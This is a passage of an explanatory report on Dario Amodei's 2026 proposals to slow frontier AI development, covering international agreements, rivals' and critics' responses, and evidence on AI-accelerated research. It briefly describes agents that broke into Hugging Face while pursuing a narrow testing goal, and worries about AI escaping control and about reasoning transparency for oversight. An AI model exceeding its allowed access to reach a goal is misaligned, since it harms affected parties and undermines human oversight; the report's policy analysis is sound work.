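Suppose these measures slowed China to 0.8 months of progress per calendar month. US companies at half speed would then keep their lead for 40 months and gain 20 months for safety work instead of 12. Amodei hoped for a larger effect, and believed that if governments and companies enforced the measures well, they could significantly widen the US lead over the next 3–5 years, the period when he thought AI would matter most geopolitically.

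This is close to his January policy on chips, but he thought then that the resulting lead could justify only a slight slowdown. By September, he was using a similar policy to support a plan to slow frontier AI development across the US.

### Agreements with authoritarian governments

Amodei wrote that any cooperation with China would give the democracies more time to pace their own development. Only governments can act on this part of the plan, and he expected it to be much harder than getting companies to agree.

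His main worry was cheating. If the US severely restricted its own AI because it believed that China would do the same, and China then broke the agreement, China might become geopolitically dominant. He thought the Chinese government would have similar fears about the US. So an agreement should either have extremely reliable verification or be limited enough that a violation would not threaten either side's survival. He described four levels of agreement, from the easiest to the hardest, which 阿波罗新闻网 quotes in full:

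1. Countries ban particular uses of AI that are plainly dangerous, such as making biological weapons or allowing users to make them. Amodei thought the chances of this were good, because bioterrorism would hurt everyone.
2. Both sides test models for serious risks before release, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and misalignment. A global standards body could oversee this. He thought countries could set one up, but that giving it real power would be difficult, since either side might secretly deploy untested models for military use.
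3. Countries agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He considered this difficult but not impossible.
4. Governments substantially limit the overall speed of AI development, or even pause it. He supported proposing this, but thought it unlikely to happen soon.

The order roughly follows how much a country could gain by cheating. A government would put its own population at risk by secretly helping terrorists make a pathogen, but it might overturn the balance of power if it secretly kept developing AI during a global pause. Amodei therefore thought the temptation to break a pause would be enormous and that countries would need very high confidence in the verification.

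The speed limit is the most interesting of the four because it would act directly on recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Amodei most. He argued that slowing it from an extreme pace to a somewhat fast one would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might make the world much safer. He compared the limit to SALT, the Cold War negotiations in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Each side kept enough missiles to deter the other, but the limits reduced the damage they could do.

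The comparison is helpful because it distinguishes limiting a dangerous technology from giving it up. It is less helpful on verification, because satellites could photograph missile silos but can't show how quickly a company's models are improving its training methods.

A small amount of cheating could also compound. Suppose the limit lets a measure of AI capability double every six months, but one country secretly lets it double every four months. After a year, the measure has grown by a factor of 4 in the honest country and 8 in the cheating one. After two years, the factors are 16 and 64. Amodei's claim that a speed limit would have little downside is plausible if both sides keep to it or catch violations early, but much less plausible if a violation can go unnoticed for two years.

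Amodei's January objection about enforcement still stands, but its strength varies across the four levels. It remains close to decisive against a general slowdown and is much weaker against a ban on making biological weapons with AI. He was still unsure about the middle of the range. He told CBS that everyone should eventually set a speed limit together, and that he did not know whether this was possible but they should try, 观察者网 reported.

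He also wanted any global agreement to preserve the lead of the US and its allies, at least in the near term. Amodei argued that export controls would make China more willing to cooperate, because they would give the democracies more leverage. That could be right if China's leaders expect to stay behind and want the restrictions lifted. But if they expect to catch up, an agreement that preserves the US lead would require them to give up something they think they can win. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the plan's need for a wider lead, because if the US relaxed the controls in return for an agreement, it would lose some of the time the controls were meant to provide.

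Even if formal agreements failed, Amodei saw some value in changing informal norms. Countries could share what they learned about recursive self-improvement and misaligned models, so each could see that recklessness was not in its own interest. This would require much less trust than a treaty, because a government that believes its own AI might escape its control has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

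### What the November essay changed

On 30 November, Amodei published an early outline of the legislation he wanted, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The fourth principle was a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth was pacing. Amodei had already proposed the speed limit as his third level of agreement with authoritarian governments. As domestic law, the US could adopt it without waiting for China to sign anything.

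Amodei also proposed giving states more room to regulate AI. In June, he had accepted that Congress could override state AI laws on the matters a federal law covered, if that law was at least as strong as his proposed framework. In the November passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

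Lifland observed that Amodei said little about international agreement, and inferred that Amodei thought a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks very small. Amodei's summary of his September plan still included coordination with China.

He did sound more opposed to a pause. In September he had supported proposing one to other governments, although he doubted they would agree. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it applies much less to a verified pause that includes China. But he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, which would count against a global pause too.

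## How rivals, officials and critics answered

Amodei's plan depended on his competitors, and most of them quickly said they agreed with him. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had done so publicly by the evening of 12 September, and the head of Microsoft followed the next day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, described this as the first brake the AI industry had applied to itself. By his account, officials in Washington and Beijing left it to the companies to slow down.

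Other people opposed a coordinated slowdown, thought Amodei's plan was too weak, or distrusted the companies that would carry it out. His supporters differed on what they were agreeing to.

### The rivals who agreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He promised embedded evaluators but adopted no other part of the plan. He did not name a limit on the rate of progress or a date by which OpenAI would slow down.

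Altman made a fuller case the next day, arguing that focusing on safety would have a downside, but one worth accepting to keep people confident that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed Bloomberg's story, added that he did not think competitive pressure on the US could excuse recklessness, or letting capabilities advance faster than alignment and monitoring. This is a concession, because companies usually cite competition as their reason for not slowing down.

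Altman also wanted a federal framework for regulating AI and Washington's help with international coordination. But he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* (2026). Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping.

Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reported that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned that people might lose control of powerful AI systems or that a few entities might end up with too much of the power AI brings. A coordinated slowdown could reduce the danger of losing control but worsen the concentration of power if the few companies already at the frontier got to decide when others could pass them.

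OpenAI later followed through on outside evaluators, at least in part, by signing agreements with four of them on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought they were well chosen but had less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. On 30 November, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, which would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. This goes further than his September reply, though a limit on capability doesn't restrict how fast a company may approach it.

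Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". His endorsement had the fewest caveats of the four, and it did not commit xAI to anything.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to the Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety. Legg found Amodei's idea worth considering but said people still had to discuss how to carry it out, as reported in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

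Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for what they considered a worrying decline in transparency. The most advanced models do some of their reasoning in text that people can read, which gives outsiders a rare chance to see why a model did something. Shah and Dragan thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to preserve this transparency, and that regulation might help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models as long as they designed transparency into them. Companies could do this without slowing down much, so people who share the researchers' worry need not support Amodei's proposal.

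Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote a post welcoming embedded evaluators and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", according to the Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He wanted companies to turn safety ideas into working mechanisms, and said Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own models and invite public comment on it. The article mentions no plan to slow the development of those models or to let evaluators into Microsoft.

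Nadella's main reservation was that advanced AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and he wanted many countries and fields, including academia, to have a say. He also wanted open models, which anyone can download and run, to thrive alongside closed ones. It is hard to see how open models would fit into a slowdown, because a company can hold a closed model at a checkpoint for as long as necessary but can't recall an open one once people have copied the weights.

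### Slowing down in order to go faster

The agreement so far rests on fear of what AI might do. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) offered a reason to slow down that might appeal to people who mainly want AI to arrive soon. Rao summed it up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about how hurried people make mistakes and then lose time fixing them.

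For example, suppose a company developing AI at full speed loses four months of every year to accidents and the shutdowns that follow, so it makes eight months of progress a year. A company that avoided the accidents by working at 80% of full speed would make 9.6 months of progress a year and get ahead.

The result depends on how much time the company loses to accidents. Parekh recounts that in June 2026, days after Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous models, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Even if an interruption like this stopped all of the company's development and happened every year, avoiding it would make up for a slowdown of only about 5%. Speed alone would justify halving the pace of development only if the company would otherwise lose half of every year to accidents.

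So the accelerationist case supports a mild slowdown reasonably well. It gives much weaker support for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, unless one expects accidents far worse than any so far, in which case it starts to resemble Amodei's own argument.

### Opposition to a coordinated slowdown

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said the companies were free to slow down without first demanding regulation. His argument has some merit, since no law requires Anthropic to train a larger model. If Amodei believes that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months, it is fair to ask why he would wait for Congress before slowing down.

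Amodei's worry about being overtaken explains why he wants his rivals to slow down too, but not why Anthropic couldn't have done more by itself in September than let evaluators in. By the end of November it was doing a little more. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, an early and expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

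Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these steps. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, Sacks and Amodei were both correct: a company can slow down voluntarily, but small voluntary steps don't delay progress much.

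Sacks's argument is also weaker for companies that want to slow down together, because they might need the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay came out, so he was objecting to the general mood rather than to Amodei's plan. According to 凤凰网, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which DeepMind defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human brain, had already arrived, and he cited GPT-6 Astra as evidence. Legg, who was willing to consider a slowdown, disagreed that AGI had arrived and put the chance of even a minimal version by 2028 at 50%.

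Huang has an interest in the outcome because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. But Parekh, who does not run a chip company, also opposed the call to slow down. Parekh had covered the July break-in at Hugging Face as growing pains in a new technology, and he noted that Amodei now treated it as something closer to an escape.

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, made a broader objection in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026). He rejected the premise behind the slowdown "in favor of doubt in our ability to foresee the future" and faith that people would work things out as they went. He particularly criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has many supporters among people worried about AI. He argued that if one gives everyone who might ever live the same moral weight as people alive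 today, almost any innovation looks too risky.

This is a serious problem for arguments that depend on very small chances of human extinction. It matters less for the September essay, whose most concrete warning was about a network of hijacked computers doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year. Someone can care only about people alive today and still want to prevent that. Thompson's doubt about forecasting applies more directly to this warning, since Amodei could be wrong about what agents will be able to do in 6–12 months. But the danger could also arrive sooner than he expects.

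### The charge of self-interest

Thompson accepted that concern for safety motivated the call to slow down, but thought a slowdown would also suit the leading AI companies. He argued that the models' rapid improvement had created several "overhangs", or gaps between the models and the businesses around them, and that slower progress would give the companies time to close these gaps.

Thompson began with what he called the capability overhang, which concerns the "harness", the software that gives an AI agent's model tools and manages its work. Six months earlier, he had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn large profits because they built the model and the harness together, and customers would find it hard to match the combination. He had since become less sure. He had built his own harness, with difficulty, and Nadella had told him that Microsoft used one harness with models from OpenAI,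 Anthropic and others. If customers can swap models this easily, the model makers have more reason to want time to improve the products around their models. Nadella has a commercial reason to want many models to choose from.

Trent (2026) was much blunter in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. He wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department called "existential risk" (danger to humanity's survival). He added that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", a lasting protection against competitors. He found the timing suspicious because Amodei's essay came days after Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's report on how people misuse Claude.

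The companies had a lot of money at stake. The stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). SpaceX also does substantial AI business. Altman told Fortune, in an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay, that OpenAI would not list in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment and the question of how industry and governments could work together.

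Anthropic went on preparing its own stock market listing. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing what technology executives write, believed Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He pointed out that the company was telling investors about a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it could in theory earn if it captured all the business open to it. Anthropic had also made a profit for two consecutive quarters.

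OpenAI did better than Anthropic by that test, yet Karpf trusted Altman less than he trusted Amodei. A company can have many reasons to postpone a share sale, so the test is not a very good measure of sincerity. It is still relevant, because a promise to slow down becomes harder to keep once a company has public shareholders and more people expect it to grow quickly.

Critics who cite self-interest make several claims, and the evidence for them varies. One is that warnings about danger are advertising, because a product that might take over the internet must be impressive. That may well be true of some warnings, but a promise to slow down also gives investors reason to expect slower growth. On 14 September, the first day of trading after the essay and Altman's replies, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell by 13%, and Samsung and SK Hynix each fell by more than 4%, according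 to 凤凰网. SoftBank's investors had also just learned that OpenAI would not list that year, so the slowdown can't explain the whole fall. Still, one would not expect these falls if investors had taken the warnings as advertising.

Another claim is that slowing down protects whichever company is ahead. Karpf believed that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. Whether he is right depends on how the slowdown works. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. If both companies halve their pace, the rival will need six months to match Anthropic's current model, so Anthropic can sell the better product for twice as long. A checkpoint would narrow the lead, because Anthropic's model would reach it first and have to wait for certification while the rival caught up. Amodei preferred checkpoints for the companies, and he thought limits on computing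 power or on the internal use of AI would be easier to game. Checkpoints could still hurt newcomers, which would have less money to produce evidence for the certifiers.

Karpf also argued that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, by requiring its rivals to do the testing and auditing it already does. This is close to a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The June episode is some evidence against the charge, because the government first used its power over models against Anthropic, but it doesn't refute it, since a company can lobby for rules that later hurt it.

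Amodei had anticipated some of this criticism. He wrote that Anthropic had studied AI's risks, informed the public about them and argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, “doomerism”, or regulatory capture". He added that the company had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. This describes Anthropic's record more than it rebuts the criticism, and critics who distrust the company are unlikely to accept its own account.

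Amodei was fairly open about the commercial side, writing that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A voluntary plan probably has to offer something like this, because companies are unlikely to join one that ruins them. Thompson could be right that slowing down suits the leading companies, which would make the plan more likely to happen.

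Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether agents broke into Hugging Face, since others have investigated that. They matter more when readers have to rely on his judgement, as with his claim that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

### Too weak, or in the wrong hands

Karpf's more basic complaint was that Amodei was asking people to trust the AI industry to regulate itself, which Karpf thought would go as badly as it had in other industries. Embedded evaluators would not reassure him unless they had the force of government behind them. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could push companies into a race to the bottom, and he did not regard any particular future for AI as inevitable, because regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable.

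He wanted public authorities to act instead. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Khan had argued that the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Unlike an antitrust waiver, this would not require the companies' agreement.

Karpf is a little unfair to the essay, since Amodei did call for regulation. Karpf's point about who designs the rules is harder to answer. In November Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position on liability, but he was still the one proposing the principles.

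Nadella and Karpf both objected to a few AI companies deciding for everyone. Nadella wanted a larger group, including Microsoft, to take part in the decisions, while Karpf wanted government to have the power to overrule the companies. Lifland, in his response to the November essay, agreed that government should be able to block models. He expected officials to make contested decisions, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks reliably, but he preferred this to letting companies judge the dangers of their own products.

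Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, had been asking companies to slow down for longer than most. His institute organised the open letter of 2023. He told the Associated Press that the companies and their employees had realised they were building Skynet, the AI that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that nobody would win a race to build it. He said it had become clear that "they’re not really prepared to control the AI systems they’re racing to create".

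Those remarks describe the danger without assessing Amodei's three steps. But if Aguirre is right, the plan has a gap at the beginning, because outside evaluators can report that a company has lost control of a model but can't supply a method of control that researchers haven't invented.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has the most developed alternative. Its *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August, more than a month before Amodei's essay. Lifland's 1 December post for the group answers the November essay, but much of it also applies to the September one. Its central argument is that the US probably needs an international agreement. Lifland thinks a slowdown must last far longer than a year or two, and the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. The group wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time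 and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

If the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the group would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

This fallback closely resembles Amodei's September plan, which also tied the slowdown to the US lead. The main difference is that Amodei starts with the steps that companies in democracies can take, while the AI Futures Project would try for the global agreement first. Its approach could achieve much more if China agreed, but if China kept developing AI during the talks, a full pause would use up the US lead twice as fast as working at half speed.

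The group also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow companies down. His checkpoints require something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap would slow a company down even if nobody knew how to judge whether its models were aligned.

Lifland was more positive about the waiting periods in the November essay. Amodei wanted the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and to let a government agency extend the wait. Lifland projected that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He considered these delays helpful but too short. By his estimate, even the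 longer delay would fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had asked for in September.

### Four questions in dispute

Amodei, Altman and Legg said AI progress must not outrun safety work, and Aguirre thought the companies were already unprepared. Lifland expected the gap between the two to take many years to close. Thompson doubted that anyone could see far enough ahead to plan around such a gap. Parekh pointed to one forecast that people will be able to check, Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet, which covers March to September 2027.

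Amodei saw the Hugging Face incident as a warning of what a more capable swarm might do, while Parekh called it growing pains. The Associated Press noted that some researchers disliked the word "rogue" because it makes AI sound too human when the agents were working towards a goal that people had set. OpenAI described the agents as going to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal. That description may be more accurate than "rogue", but it isn't obviously more comforting, since people will keep giving goals to more capable agents.

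**Can outsiders verify that a company is slowing down?** Altman and Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators, and the AI Futures Project supported requiring them by law. Karpf thought evaluators would achieve little without government power behind them. Amodei wanted them to look for evidence of alignment, while the AI Futures Project wanted them to check that companies were limiting their computing power. Such limits are probably easier to measure but, in Amodei's view, also easier to game.

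**Can rivals agree to slow down?** Sacks thought companies could start slowing down without an agreement or a law. Amodei thought they needed both, and that governments would have to permit talks between them. The AI Futures Project thought even a successful agreement among US companies wouldn't be enough without China. So far the companies had agreed on a principle, but none had accepted a limit that a competitor could hold it to.

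## Is AI progress outrunning safety work?

Amodei's first concern was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The speed and the cause need separate evidence, because a company might speed up by buying more chips, and AI might do much of a company's work without its models improving any faster. His case for slowing down also depends on safety research falling behind, and companies have published much less about whether it is.

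### What Amodei cited

Amodei linked to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), and to a page from the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects. Pachocki strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He based this on unpublished "internal results" that readers cannot check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released the same day, 6 September, reports that until June, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

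These figures fit Amodei's timing, but they mostly measure how much researchers use AI. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a workday to the total. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures did, and noted that its computing power had also grown, making it easier to run more experiments. People still did most of the high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human intervention more than half the time.

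Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers a wider range of measurements, but they end in May 2026, too early to show a change that began that summer. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warned against reading it as a speedup in real training.

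Claude was less impressive at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step from what the researcher knew at the time. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

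It is unclear how much faster research goes when engineers produce eight times as much code. Anthropic thought the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that it implied researchers were more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*, but he acknowledged that some of his colleagues disagreed.

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every finding requires a fixed amount of each. If AI then wrote the code instantly, they could produce only twice as many findings and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that research doesn't depend on code this strictly or that much of the extra code is less valuable. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since Anthropic mentioned that its staff now used Claude for long-deferred cleanup and other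 work they would not otherwise have done.

Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company again thought was somewhat high. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

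One industry-wide measure on the page is METR's estimate of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI models fail at it half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months, or growing about threefold a year, and was now doubling every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, though the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

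Growth in task length is an imperfect measure of growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from about two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's examples go from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The first increase is a larger multiple, but part of it falls in the range where difficulty barely rises. If Fithian is right, recent progress may be more impressive than it looks from the multiples alone.

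### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most striking evidence of faster progress came on 22 November, ten weeks after Amodei's essay, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly so that companies could use it to agree on limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it further to reason, follow instructions or act as an agent. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a model that sees "I really like" has a lower loss if it gave a higher probability to the actual next word, "chocolate".

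Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, wrote for METR that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI tested all 13 models in the data on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The typical probability that OpenAI's best model assigned to the correct next piece of code had been rising by about 2% a year, and was now rising by about 17% a year. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

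METR's fitted line bends in February, several months before the summer. The date is uncertain because there are so few models, but the change probably began before OpenAI's agents were doing more work than its people. LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

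The record fits that account fairly well. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. A company catching up after a long delay can improve very quickly for a while, but it slows down when it runs out of old ideas to apply. If AI is speeding up the research, each better model should help with the next, and the rapid improvement could continue.

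OpenAI's measurement might also explain some of the bend. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, added that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, but he still thought the acceleration was probably real.

The choice of test also matters, because a model trained on more or better code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it improves less at other things. Training data can have a large effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it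 by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments were tiny by frontier standards and do not show what OpenAI changed in 2026.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026) raised the same limitation when he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

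Loss stayed almost flat during years when models became much more useful, and it might now be falling quickly without a matching jump in capabilities. Two capability indices did not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

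The indices could also be missing some progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. When the best models can pass almost every task in a test, their scores can't rise much further, however quickly they improve.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

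METR also estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own index of capabilities, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence.

Outsiders can't do much to check that judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions about risk. Even with access to the redacted evidence, they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

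Anthropic's acceleration could plausibly have come from reasoning models and reinforcement learning rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its public index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that did not reason step by step. The faster pace began when companies introduced reasoning models and used much more reinforcement learning, at a time when agents were still too weak to have contributed much.

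In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had added a second doubling to the first, the frontier should by then have been advancing about four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, each company had sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have made the same change in training later.

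Another result from Epoch AI supports this explanation. Progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that, which may be why progress on the test had not accelerated.

However, a new training method and help from AI could both have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. So AI could have helped somewhat after the jump, though less than the 1.9-fold figure might suggest.

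Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

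In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be accurate. Suppose an improvement used to take ten weeks of work, four on code and six on everything else. AI then makes the coding four times as fast, so the same work takes seven weeks. But researchers have already made the easier improvements, and the next one requires 43% more work, so it takes ten weeks again. AI is a major factor in that improvement, which would have taken more than 14 weeks without it, but a chart of the company's progress would show no acceleration.

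Google DeepMind's 88% is also compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because Anthropic counted the lines of code that Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind counted the changes in which a person played some part. If an agent writes a thousand lines and an engineer corrects one, AI has written almost all of the code, but the change still counts toward Google DeepMind's figure.

The other reports also measure different things. OpenAI's record covers pretraining on one sample of code, METR's estimate for Anthropic covers benchmark scores since October 2025, and OpenAI's agent workdays figure measures effort. A company can do well on one measure and see no change on another.

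Together they are good evidence that progress sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic in the year before December 2026. They don't show that the whole industry became drastically faster that summer, or that AI was the main cause. Amodei has seen non-public data, but METR saw some of the same kind and was less certain. His case for slowing down doesn't depend entirely on the cause, since safety work could fall behind progress of any kind, but the cause matters a lot for how long the acceleration will last.

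### The speed of safety research

None of these companies has published a record of safety progress comparable to OpenAI's record of loss. The closest thing to a measurement of whether AI speeds up safety research is an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2026, in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

The experiment measured how much of the gap between two scores a supervision method could close. The lower score was the weak supervisor's own, and the upper was the strong model's when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that produced a score of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. Anthropic's agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

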